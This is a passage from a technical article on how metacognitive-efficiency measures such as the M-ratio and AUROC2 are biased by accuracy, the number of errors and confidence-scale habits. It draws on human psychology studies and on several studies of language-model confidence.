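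The figure of −0.18 may understate how much the M-ratio depends on accuracy, since a noisy measure has a large standard deviation and hence a small Cohen's d. Rahnev acknowledges this problem, though he found that most of the 17 measures were about equally precise. In the two larger data sets, each person's M-ratio is estimated from only about 105 trials per half, and the ratio is unstable with so few. Even so, Rahnev's and Guggenmos's results agree in direction. For people doing two-choice tasks at moderate difficulty, the M-ratio removes nearly all of the advantage that skill gives to meta-d′ and leaves a slight bias in favour of weaker performance.

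### Lucky guesses

Most of these experiments use perceptual tasks, in which evidence comes in degrees. On a test of knowledge, a person may know some answers and guess the rest. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, describe two students taking a ten-question test with four options per question. One knows two answers and the other knows six, and both are perfectly aware of which ones they know. On average, the weaker student guesses two more correctly and scores 4, while the stronger guesses one more and scores 7. The weaker student therefore has more correct answers given with low confidence. If the low ratings vary at random among the guesses, AUROC2 is 0.75 for the weaker student and 0.93 for the stronger.

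Vuorre and Metcalfe first examined six data sets from four-option mathematics tests, each taken by 86 to 99 school pupils or university students. In all six, the confidence of students with higher marks better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then simulated students whose confidence depended on whether they knew the answer, and held the quality of that link constant. The usual measures of sensitivity did not vary with knowledge when the simulated students could not guess, but rose strongly with it when they could guess from two or four options. None of the slopes in the real data was significantly steeper than guessing alone would produce, though one came close.

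In a further experiment, 100 people answered 120 general-knowledge questions, some by choosing between two options and some by typing. They got 72% of the two-option questions right and 41% of the typed ones. Confidence separated right from wrong answers about twice as well when people had to type, although their knowledge was presumably the same. The correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was 0.28 for two-option questions and 0.12 for typed ones. The difference between the correlations supports the guessing account, but not decisively, because it was only just significant on one of the three measures and the correlation for typed answers may not be zero.

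The assumption that students either know an answer or know nothing about it is also too simple. In the mathematics data, answers with the lowest confidence rating were right 25% of the time among the weakest third of students, the rate expected from blind guessing among four options. Among the strongest third, such answers were right 40% of the time, so those students probably had partial knowledge or had ruled out some of the options.

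None of the measures in this study corrects for skill. Vuorre and Metcalfe mention the M-ratio as an attractive alternative for two-choice tasks because skill does not inherently constrain it, but it still depends on skill under their own model of guessing. Suppose two systems answer true-or-false questions. One knows 40% of the answers, the other knows 80%, and both guess the rest. Each gives high confidence to 90% of the answers it knows and to 10% of its guesses, so their self-monitoring is identical. If neither system is biased towards "true" or "false", their scores are as follows.

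| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| AUROC2 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| d′ | 1.05 | 2.56 |
| meta-d′ | 2.13 | 3.34 |
| M-ratio | 2.03 | 1.30 |

The stronger system scores higher on AUROC2, but the weaker one scores higher on the M-ratio, and by a larger margin. Both ratios exceed 1 because, under the normal-curve model, some wrong answers should rest on strong misleading evidence. In this example every wrong answer is a guess, and guesses are unusually easy to recognise. Real knowledge lies between all-or-nothing recall and smoothly varying evidence, so the distortion is likely to be smaller in practice. But the distortion could well be larger for questions of fact than for the perceptual tasks that supply most of the human data.

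### From people to language models

There are several reasons not to adjust the M-ratios of AI systems using the slope that Guggenmos found in people.

Human studies cover a narrower range of skill. In about 85% of the studies in the Confidence Database, average accuracy was between 65% and 85%, and Guggenmos's finer-grained averages stop at a d′ of 3.1. Rahnev excluded anyone whose accuracy was below 60% or above 95%, because their scores can be unstable. An unbiased language model that gets 95% of two-choice questions right has a d′ of 3.3, so comparisons between strong models are often at or beyond the upper limit of the human data. Human data are also sparse for weak models. Guggenmos's simulations suggest that the ratio may collapse near chance, but his data include too few people in that range to test this, and Rahnev advises aiming for a d′ above 1.

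The source of the difference in skill also matters. Rahnev restricted his analysis to changes in the stimulus, such as contrast, because there is little reason to think that these alter someone's capacity for self-monitoring. He warns that the argument does not apply to changes that add mental load, such as a simultaneous second task. Two language models given the same questions differ in ability, while the difficulty of the stimulus stays the same. In the calculation with three observers, this corresponds more closely to sharper evidence than to easier stimuli, and with sharper evidence the M-ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.40 as d′ rose from 1 to 3.

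Human evidence on changes of this kind is scarce. Guggenmos describes a study by Bang and colleagues in which people trained on a perceptual task for several days. The team's simulations had predicted that reducing perceptual noise would lower metacognitive efficiency, and efficiency did fall during training. This is closer to comparing a weaker model with a stronger one than anything in Rahnev's data. Still, a few days of practice at a visual task differ greatly from the changes in data, size and training that separate one language model from another.

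A researcher can measure a language model's confidence by asking it to state a number, which is called verbalised confidence, or by calculating a number from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its possible answers. Noise in verbalised confidence may behave like noise added during reporting, especially if the model often repeats a few values. Confidence calculated from token probabilities avoids the reporting step but may be wrong in other ways. The M-ratio may therefore vary with d′ differently for the two measures, and neither relationship necessarily matches the human one.

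Applying the human slope could widen the spurious gap between observers. In the noisy-report case, the M-ratio was 0.61 at a d′ of 1 and 0.73 at a d′ of 3, so the stronger observer already scored 0.12 higher. The human slope would add another 0.16 to the stronger observer's score, widening the gap to 0.28. With sharper evidence, the same adjustment would reduce the gap, but only by about half.

### When skill and self-monitoring are really linked

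So far, every link between skill and the M-ratio has counted as measurement error, but some of these links may be real. The best-known argument for a real link comes from work on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do worst on a task tend to overestimate themselves most. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack the knowledge a task requires make more mistakes and are also less able to notice them. For example, judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one.

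The pattern alone does not prove the explanation. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) modelled people as estimating their own ability by combining prior beliefs with evidence about how well they have done. In this model, two mechanisms could produce the effect, separately or together. People might start with similar beliefs about their ability and revise them too little, so weak performers would overestimate themselves. Or weak performers might be worse at telling whether they had solved each problem. To separate these explanations, the researchers repeated earlier experiments with about 4,000 people, and the results favoured a model in which low performers are less sensitive to evidence about their own answers. *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect* had earlier presented a Bayesian model that also attributed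 poor self-assessment to prior beliefs and imperfect skill at judging correctness.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the double burden with the measures discussed here. They gave 151 university students and graduates visual reasoning puzzles, each with two possible solutions. Participants completed 48 puzzles that measured their skill, then completed 90 more and rated their confidence after each one. Afterwards they estimated their overall performance, and these estimates showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Meta-d′ rose with d′ (rank correlation 0.66), but the M-ratio showed no clear correlation with d′ (−0.13, 95% interval −0.29 to 0.05). McIntosh and colleagues concluded that weak performers have less information to base their confidence on but use it as efficiently as anyone else. They also found that differences in task performance, rather than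 in metacognition, accounted for the overestimation.

Jansen and colleagues' finding need not conflict with this. Low skill alone would make it hard for weak performers to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, even if they were ideal observers. Their efficiency would be low only if they did this worse than an ideal observer of the same skill, and McIntosh and colleagues found no sign that they did. The McIntosh study is one of the more relevant to language models because its participants differed in ability at an intellectual task while the puzzles stayed the same.

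This result does not settle how far the corrected score depends on accuracy. McIntosh and colleagues point out that having d′ in the denominator of the M-ratio tends to make the correlation more negative, which could hide a modest positive link. They also measured skill on the separate set of 48 puzzles, so the two scores did not share errors, and the correlation was nearly the same, at −0.12. But using separate puzzles does not remove a bias that comes from how confidence is generated, as in the case of sharper evidence. With 90 rated answers per person, the individual ratios are also noisy, which weakens any correlation. The researchers excluded six unusually high ratios, all from people with low d′, which would tend to make a negative correlation look weaker.

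Guggenmos suggests that skill and self-monitoring may have a real positive link, since people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and that this link may partly mask a stronger negative bias in the measure. He also considers a real negative link, which could arise if effort spent on the answer leaves less for judging it. The correlations in his data don't show which possibility is correct. He still places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a measure is independent of skill, and recommends controlling for d′.

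Controlling for d′ is risky when the same cause improves both skill and self-monitoring. Suppose a developer trains a language model to check its work before it answers. Checking corrects some mistakes, so d′ goes up. It also exposes doubtful steps, so the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more efficiently. Adjusting for d′ when comparing the trained model with its predecessor can then remove part of the improvement that the comparison was meant to detect. With only three or four models, a straight line relating self-monitoring to d′ can also account for almost any difference in self-monitoring that happens to follow skill.

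Varying question difficulty separately for each model would provide better evidence. If a model's M-ratio changes as its questions get easier, the change probably reflects the measure or the way that model produces confidence, since the model is the same. If two models still have different ratios on questions where their d′ values match, their difference in overall skill is much less likely to explain the gap.

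## Trial counts, error counts and precision

Two language models that answer the same 500 questions do not yield equally precise M-ratios. If a model performs near chance, its d′ is small, and dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies every error. If a model is nearly always right, it gives few wrong answers, and meta-d′ depends on the ratings of wrong answers as well as right ones. M-ratios are most precise for models between these extremes. This imprecision is separate from the bias discussed above and would remain even if the M-ratio corrected perfectly for skill.

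### Errors in the numerator and the denominator

The standard error (SE) of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. For an M-ratio of M, it is approximately

SE(M) ≈ √(SE(meta-d′)² + M² × SE(d′)²) / d′

An error in meta-d′ changes the ratio M by that error divided by d′, and an equal error in d′ changes it M times as much. The formula adds the squares of these two changes because the errors are assumed to be independent, so they sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes cancel.

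The table applies the formula to hypothetical models that answer 250 positive and 250 negative questions without response bias. Each has a true M-ratio of 0.8, rates its confidence as high or low, and gives the high rating to half of its correct answers. The standard errors of d′ and meta-d′ come from the usual large-sample approximations.

| d′ | Accuracy | Expected wrong answers | SE of d′ | SE of meta-d′ | SE of M-ratio |
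|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 201 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 69% | 154 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 84% | 79 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 93% | 33 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 98% | 11 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.33 |

When d′ is 0.5, the formula gives √(0.19² + 0.8² × 0.11²)/0.5, or 0.42. When d′ is 2, it gives √(0.26² + 0.8² × 0.14²)/2, or 0.14. The second result is smaller, even though both d′ and meta-d′ are less precise, because the denominator is four times as large. The weaker model's 95% range is about 0 to 1.6, which extends from random ratings to far better than ideal. Matching the stronger model's precision would take nine times as many questions, about 4,500.

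At a d′ of 4, the ratio is imprecise again, this time because meta-d′ is imprecise. The expected number of high-confidence wrong answers is only 0.1, so most tests of this length would contain none. The large-sample approximations are unreliable with so few of these answers, so 0.33 is only a rough guide.

Assuming independent errors is reasonable for an unbiased model, because the fit depends on the spread of ratings within right and wrong answers, not on the number of each. In a biased model, errors in d′ and c also affect meta-d′ through the fixed criterion. If a batch of questions happens to be easy, d′ and meta-d′ can rise together. Their errors then partly cancel, and the formula overstates the uncertainty.

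The formula also works well only when the error in d′ is small compared with d′. With 100 questions instead of 500, the 95% range for the weakest model's d′ would run from about 0 to 1. The ratio's denominator could then be almost zero, and a single standard error would not describe the ratio's uncertainty well.

### Running out of wrong answers

At 80% accuracy, 500 questions produce 100 wrong answers. At 98% accuracy, they produce 10. Suppose a model gives high confidence to a fifth of its wrong answers. The standard error of that share is 4 percentage points with 100 wrong answers and 13 points with 10, and the 490 correct answers do nothing to reduce it. The stronger model would have to answer 5,000 questions to produce 100 wrong answers. (Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 trials per model, which would leave at least 200 errors even at this accuracy.)

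AUROC2 is also imprecise when there are few wrong answers, because it is an average with one value per wrong answer. That value is the share of correct answers that received higher confidence than the wrong answer.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (August 2026) shows how quickly this becomes a problem. In its test, a model reads short invented case descriptions, decides whether each patient's symptoms fit an Alzheimer-type disorder or cognitive impairment caused by depression, and states its confidence from 0 to 100. The study presented each of 36 cases with a definite answer in three prompt formats, giving 108 scored answers per model. The error counts below follow from the reported accuracies.

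| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

Gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC2, which the study takes as a sign that better models do not necessarily have more informative confidence. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because gpt-4.1-mini gave only four wrong answers. Each one determines a quarter of its AUROC2, so the gap between the two models would have disappeared if just one wrong answer had ranked below a further 35% of the correct answers in confidence. The study describes the comparison as exploratory.

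Gpt-5.5 made no mistakes to compare with its correct answers, so its self-monitoring score is undefined rather than poor. Its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence and with whether information was missing, which suggests that it could have separated right from wrong answers on a harder test. The study recommends adding cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses.

Short tests can make scores impossible to compute even when overall accuracy is moderate. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six models could tell words they had produced themselves from words a user had supplied. In their second experiment, they tested the models at the end of each simulated conversation and calculated the correlation between confidence and correctness separately for the two kinds of word, so each correlation rested on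 only 5 or 10 judgements. About 5,190 of the 9,600 possible correlations could not be computed because the answers were all right or all wrong, or the confidence ratings were all the same.

Such gaps are not random, because a conversation gives a score only if the model gets some of the words right and some wrong. Without feedback, one version of Google's Gemma 3 model got every self-produced word wrong in 376 of 400 conversations and every one right in the other 24, so it had no score for those words. An average over the remaining scores therefore describes different kinds of conversation for different models.

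### Filling empty cells

The formula for d′ fails when a hit rate is 1 or a false-alarm rate is 0, because the corresponding z is infinite. A common solution, the Hautus correction, adds 0.5 to the number of "positive" answers and 1 to the number of questions of each kind. The correction makes d′ computable, but when performance is near the ceiling, it can also determine most of the result.

Gpt-4.1-nano, for example, had an accuracy of 93.5% in the main analysis of the medical-reasoning study, which means seven wrong answers, one more than in the comparison of models. All seven were Alzheimer-type cases that the model attributed to depression. Counting "Alzheimer-type" as the positive answer, the model had 47 hits in 54 cases and apparently no false alarms in the other 54. The corrected hit and false-alarm rates were 0.864 and 0.009, which give a d′ of 3.46. The meta-d′ was 1.07, so the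 M-ratio was 0.31, which looks like very inefficient self-monitoring.

The false-alarm rate of 0.009 is 0.5 divided by 55. A single false alarm would have raised it to 0.027, lowered d′ to 3.02 and, with the same meta-d′, raised the M-ratio to 0.35. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still have about a 6% chance of making none in 54 cases, so the true d′ could be about 2.7 and the M-ratio 0.39. These figures leave out the uncertainty in meta-d′, which is probably larger because the model gave no wrong "Alzheimer-type" answers whose ratings could be used in the fit. The study treats the ratio as exploratory.

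For a model with a perfect score, the corrected d′ depends only on the number of questions. With equal numbers of the two kinds of question, 108 correct answers out of 108 give a d′ of 4.72, and 1,080 out of 1,080 give 6.23. Ranjan and colleagues met a related problem in their first experiment. Every model recognised all of its own words, so one of the two rates was at its maximum and differences in d′ came only from the other. The researchers concluded that d′ no longer measured how well the models could tell the two sources apart.

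Maximum-likelihood programs often add a small number to every cell in the table of ratings, which affects accurate models most. Suppose a program adds 0.25 to each cell on a five-point scale, and the test contains 250 questions of each kind. A model with 80% accuracy gives about 50 wrong "positive" answers, and the program adds 1.25 more, or about 2% of the total. A model with 98% accuracy gives about five, so the added 1.25 makes up 20%. The addition is spread evenly over the ratings, so part of it counts as errors made with the highest confidence. This tends to lower the accurate model's meta-d′ and make its self-monitoring look worse than it is.

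Fleming's Bayesian fitting avoids these additions, but with very few wrong answers the prior has more influence on the result.

### How well human scores repeat

Psychologists have two main ways to check how reproducible a score is. Split-half reliability is the agreement between scores from two halves of each person's data, often the odd and even trials. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores from different occasions. Both are usually correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

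Guggenmos simulated groups of 100 observers who each took the same test twice. With 400 to 600 trials, the correlation between their two M-ratios was about 0.4 at 60% accuracy and about 0.8 at 80%. At 60% accuracy, 1,000 trials raised it only to 0.6. The simulated observers varied widely, from ideal self-monitors to ones that rated their confidence at random. A more uniform group would produce lower correlations with the same measurement error.

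Guggenmos split each person's trials in the Confidence Database into two halves by taking alternate trials, then correlated the M-ratios from the two halves. The correlation was at most 0.6 when each M-ratio came from fewer than 400 trials. It was around 0.7 for 400 to 600 trials and 0.85 for 600 to 800. He calls this test-retest reliability, but it is split-half reliability because both halves come from the same data. Below 400 trials, a person's score in one half was on average no closer to their score in the other half than to the group average, so he recommends at least 400 trials.

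In the following table, Rahnev's split-half reliabilities are much higher than the reliabilities across different days. The split-half figures are averages over 17 measures and three data sets. The figures across days cover only the M-ratio and come from 70 people tested over six days. They use the intraclass correlation, which also counts a general shift in scores as disagreement.

| Trials behind each score | Split-half reliability, average measure | Agreement between days, M-ratio |
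|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Each half contains the stated number of trials, so a split-half reliability of 0.86 requires 200 trials in total. Rahnev attributes the gap between his split-half results and Guggenmos's to his use of large data sets and his analysis of one experimental condition at a time. Many studies in the Confidence Database mix conditions, which can lower the agreement between halves.

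Rahnev's two columns, split-half reliability and agreement between days, are harder to reconcile. People's self-monitoring may change from day to day, which would lower the agreement between days but not between halves of the same session. That alone would not explain why the agreement between days nearly doubled, from 0.23 to 0.42, when the number of trials rose from 100 to 400. If chance error had nearly vanished at 100 trials, the agreement should have risen by only about an eighth, as split-half reliability did (from 0.86 to 0.97). This suggests that the M-ratio is still noisy at 100 trials, as Guggenmos found. The comparison is not exact because the columns cover different measures and data sets, but all 17 measures had split-half reliabilities above 0.83 at 100 trials. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to plan around the lower figures.

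Correcting for skill seems to reduce reliability. With 400 trials, the agreement between days was 0.84 for d′ and above 0.5 for the uncorrected measures, including meta-d′ and AUROC2. None of the other measures, including every ratio and difference score, reached 0.5. Rahnev suspects that the uncorrected measures are stable partly or entirely because they also reflect skill, as measured by d′.

These correlations do not transfer directly to AI systems, because they depend on how much the people in a group differ. In a comparison of three or four language models, the standard error of each model's score is more informative. The effects of accuracy and trial count should still apply, since they come from how the ratio is calculated.

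### Dealing with extreme ratios

Short tests produce some M-ratios that are far from plausible. Guggenmos found that in studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 4% of ratios were negative and 10% were above 1.5. He compared several ways of handling these implausible values.

Bounding replaces every ratio below 0 with 0 and every ratio above 1.6 with 1.6. Guggenmos chose these limits because they are equally far from the human median of 0.8. In his simulations, bounding made scores more reliable, especially at low accuracy and with few trials. In human data, it somewhat reduced the absolute differences between halves but left the correlations almost unchanged. It made no difference above about 600 trials. Excluding everyone outside the same limits slightly lowered reliability. Taking logarithms helped in simulations of short or difficult tests but could make reliability worse when accuracy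 was above 70%. He recommends bounding for studies with fewer than 600 trials per person.

Limits based on people may not suit language models. In the earlier example of two systems that guess when they do not know an answer, the M-ratios were 2.03 and 1.30. Bounding would lower the first to 1.60 and remove more than half of the gap. That gap was spurious, but bounding would shrink a real gap in the same way.

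These methods also affect systems differently when their scores are not equally precise. Suppose two models both have a true M-ratio of 0.3, with normally distributed errors and standard errors of 0.42 for the weaker model and 0.14 for the stronger. The weaker model's ratio will often fall below zero by chance. Over many repetitions, bounding the ratio at zero gives average scores of 0.36 for the weaker model and 0.30 for the stronger, while excluding negative results gives 0.47 and 0.31. A researcher who discards negative values as impossible would therefore tend to conclude that the weaker model monitors itself better.

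In Guggenmos's simulations, hierarchical fitting did about as well as bounding, but clearly better when accuracy was high and trials were few. Strong language models often meet those conditions. But the improvement comes from pulling uncertain scores towards a group average, which, as explained earlier, is hard to justify for a handful of unrelated models. The average also differs between studies, so Guggenmos warns against comparing scores from separate hierarchical fits.

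The choice of method also affects the rate of false positives, in which a test finds a difference between groups that have the same self-monitoring ability. By convention, researchers accept a rate of 5%. When two groups are drawn at random from the same human data, a t-test on their raw M-ratios gives a rate below 5%, probably because a few extreme ratios inflate the estimated spread. This inflation would hide real differences too. Taking logarithms or using a rank-based test brings the rate back to about 5%. Hierarchical fitting gives a rate slightly above 5% when each group has its own prior, because it pulls each person's score towards their group's average, which exaggerates chance differences between the groups. Using a prior on the difference between the groups solves this.

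Trying several measures and reporting whichever is significant raises the false-positive rate more, to about 8% with two measures and about 17% with nine. All these rates come from groups of at least 20 people. A comparison of two language models has only one ratio per model, so its uncertainty has to be estimated from the questions, and none of these figures guarantees it a false-positive rate of 5%.

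### What counts as a retest for a language model

A person who returns for a second session usually gets new trials under the same instructions on a different day. A researcher retesting a language model can repeat the same questions, ask new ones or change the prompt. Each kind of retest measures a different source of variation.

Repeating the same questions shows how much a model's answers and ratings vary at random. Ranjan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. At that setting, repeated runs should give nearly identical results, but their agreement would not mean that the score is precise. Even at higher temperatures, a model is likely to fail repeatedly on the same questions. If correctness on the same question correlates at 0.8 between runs, four runs of the same 544 questions estimate accuracy about as precisely as one run of 640 different questions.

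*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, which leaves roughly 11 to 22 wrong answers per model. The benchmark was designed to measure consistency, and a study of self-monitoring that used it would have very few errors to work with, even though the researchers had kept an initial question only if at least one model on a trial panel got it wrong at least once. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so any self-monitoring score would also depend heavily on one kind of task.

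Kelly and colleagues also measured how often models answered correctly and consistently across repeated attempts and groups of four closely related questions, and the top five averaged 85.8%. A single run can therefore misrepresent which questions a model can answer reliably, and an M-ratio calculated from that run depends partly on which lapses happened to occur.

The standard errors in the first table describe how much the results would vary if a system were retested on new questions, provided that the questions are independent. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The seven wrong answers in the main analysis of the medical-reasoning study came from two groups of three cases, each presented in three prompt formats. They therefore represent at most five separate cases, and possibly only three. The study allowed for this grouping in its regression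 analysis of confidence. Treating all seven as independent would make an AUROC2 or M-ratio look more precise than it is.

Changing the prompt can alter the behaviour the score is supposed to measure. In the medical-reasoning study, naming the two diagnoses instead of labelling them with letters lowered confidence by about 3 points. Pooling answers from both formats mixes two standards of confidence, which can lower the M-ratio in the same way as the unsteady threshold described earlier.

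The timing of the model's rating may also matter. Among human studies with at least 400 trials, Guggenmos found an average reliability of 0.83 when people gave their answer and confidence together, and 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards. Ranjan and colleagues compared similar arrangements in their first experiment. The correlation between the smallest Gemma 3 model's confidence and its correctness was 0.77 when it did the whole task in one reply and −0.28 when it gave its answer and rating in separate turns, although its accuracy also changed. Asking more questions would make both correlations more precise, but they would still support opposite conclusions about the same model.

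## Confidence scales and the habit of high or low confidence

One person may rarely rate their confidence below 8 out of 10 and another rarely above 6, even if both monitor themselves equally well. Rahnev argues that a measure of self-monitoring ability should ignore this metacognitive bias, because people can choose to give mostly high or mostly low ratings without changing their ability.

### Why the habit should not matter

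In signal detection theory, the habit is only a matter of where the confidence criteria lie. Take an ideal observer with d′ = 2 that has just two ratings, high and low, and move the point at which "high" begins:

| Distance from the dividing line at which "high" begins | All answers rated high | Correct answers rated high | Wrong answers rated high | AUROC2 | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% | 92% | 67% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
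| 1 | 52% | 59% | 14% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16% | 19% | 1% | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The M-ratio stays at 1 because the fit estimates the threshold separately from meta-d′, but AUROC2 changes. On a fine-grained scale, this observer would have an AUROC2 of 0.80 whether it tended toward high or low confidence. With only two ratings, many comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer are ties, and the threshold determines how many. AUROC2 is therefore unaffected by metacognitive bias only when the scale has enough levels and the system uses them.

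Real confidence contains noise, and the kind of noise determines whether the M-ratio still stays the same when the threshold for "high" confidence moves. Two of the noisy observers described earlier show the difference when d′ is 2. The first bases its confidence on a noisy copy of the evidence, and the threshold barely affects its M-ratio, which is 0.54, 0.53 or 0.55 if "high" begins at 0, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the line. The second works out its justified confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise enters when it reports the result. Its M-ratio falls from 0.79 if "high" begins at 0.2 to 0.73 at 0.5 and 0.58 at 0.9, because this noise easily hides differences near the top of the scale. With the second kind of noise, a lenient observer therefore looks like a much better self-monitor than a strict one, even if they differ only in where they put the threshold.

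### Creating a habit by merging ratings

To find out which pattern people follow, a researcher needs to compare the same person with two different habits. Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, created these habits artificially from existing data on five perceptual tasks in which people had rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They reduced the four ratings to two in three ways, ranging from the most lenient, where 2, 3 and 4 all counted as high, to the strictest, where only 4 did. The answers stayed the same, so d′ did too, and any change in the M-ratio had to come from the ratings.

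The M-ratio was lower under the strictest cut-off than under the most lenient one in all five tasks. Most of the drop came between the middle and strictest cut-offs, and the lenient and middle cut-offs did not give reliably different results. AUROC2 behaved more like the ideal observer in the table, rising from the lenient to the middle cut-off in two tasks and falling from the middle to the strictest in all five. Shekhar and Rahnev then ran the 20-person experiment that Rahnev later used to compare easy and hard trials. Participants rated their confidence on a continuous scale from 50 to 100. The researchers tried 49 cut-offs, and stricter ones again gave lower scores.

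Strict cut-offs can also lower the score artificially. Suppose 20 people each have a true high-confidence false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and each completes 100 trials on which a false alarm could occur. About ten will make none, and meta-d′ can't be estimated for them. The other ten will have an observed rate of at least 1%, twice the true rate, so their average meta-d′ will be too low. Shekhar and Rahnev repeated the continuous-scale analysis without any cut-off that had more than a 5% chance of producing no false alarms, and got the same main result.

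Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, used a gentler version that leaves more levels and fewer empty cells. It merges either the two lowest ratings or the two highest, so that a four-point scale becomes two different three-point scales. One participant's ratings came out like this:

| Version | Lowest rating | Middle rating | Highest rating |
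|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 and 2 merged (low confidence) | 30.2% | 53.1% | 16.7% |
| Original 3 and 4 merged (high confidence) | 3.9% | 26.3% | 69.8% |

They applied this to three online tasks, each with between 389 and 495 people after exclusions. The high-confidence version gave a higher M-ratio in all three, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.14. These effects are modest given that the merging moved average confidence by about one standard deviation. Across people, the correlation between average confidence and the M-ratio was 0.13 and 0.16 in two of the tasks and close to zero in the third, where trial difficulty varied much more.

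### Which system each measure favours

Rahnev applied the same merging to 17 measures in three data sets. In the table, a positive effect means the score rose when the recoding raised confidence. A higher score means better self-monitoring on every measure, including meta-noise, which estimates the noise in confidence from an explicit model of how that noise arises.

| Measure | Average effect of higher confidence (Cohen's d) | System it favours |
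|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 0.51 | The one with high ratings |
| meta-d′ | 0.44 | The one with high ratings |
| M-ratio | 0.27 | The one with high ratings |
| AUROC2 divided by its ideal value | 0.09 | Neither, or barely the one with high ratings |
| meta-noise | −0.21 | The one with low ratings |

Meta-noise errs in the opposite direction from the ratio measures, so Rahnev suggests using it to check their results. If one system scores better than another on both the M-ratio and meta-noise, a habit of high or low confidence is unlikely to explain the difference.

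In people, the habit of high or low confidence affects the M-ratio about as much as difficulty does, and the effect of difficulty was −0.18. If one system is both more skilful and more confident than another, its greater skill would slightly lower its M-ratio and its greater confidence would slightly raise it. The two effects may not cancel, because both figures come from people doing perceptual tasks and language models can differ far more in how they use a confidence scale.

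The M-ratio may still be measuring something real. If a person's higher confidence criteria are less steady, someone who puts the boundary between high and low ratings near the dividing line does give more informative ratings, which would benefit a user. Xue and colleagues accept that the effect doesn't make the M-ratio a bad measure in this sense. But it does mean that a change in habit can be mistaken for a change in ability. They give the example of a training study by Carpenter and colleagues, in which feedback effectively penalised low ratings and both confidence and the M-ratio went up. A follow-up by other researchers used feedback without the penalty and found no change in the M-ratio. A developer who trains a chatbot to hedge less and then measures its self-monitoring could run into the same problem.

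### How language models use the numbers

*Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026) is the largest test of rating scales on language models. Its six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of LLaMA-4 and two of Qwen3. They answered 1,000 four-option knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, 1,319 mathematical word problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to give its confidence as a whole number. Only the range of the scale changed, and the prompt always defined the lowest number as no confidence at all and the highest as absolute certainty.

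On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions, while GPT-5.2 and the larger Qwen3 model gave 95 most often, and both LLaMA-4 models gave 90 most often. These results are counts, so they don't depend on any theory of confidence.

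Dai then varied the scale in three ways. Five scales started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Three more kept 100 at the top and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. The rest had irregular limits, such as 0 to 73, 14 to 86 or 3 to 38. The table gives the M-ratios Dai reported for some of these scales, averaged over the three question sets, with AUROC for the 0–100 scale. (AUROC here is the same quantity as AUROC2.)

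| Model | AUROC, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–5 | M-ratio, 0–20 | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 60–100 | M-ratio, 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
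| Qwen3-30B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The 0–20 scale gave the highest M-ratio for every model, and 0–5 gave the lowest of the five scales that started at 0. The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 was the same at three temperature settings for the two models Dai checked, and it remained after two changes of wording for GPT-5.2. Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made no significant difference, but raising it to 60 lowered every model's M-ratio substantially.

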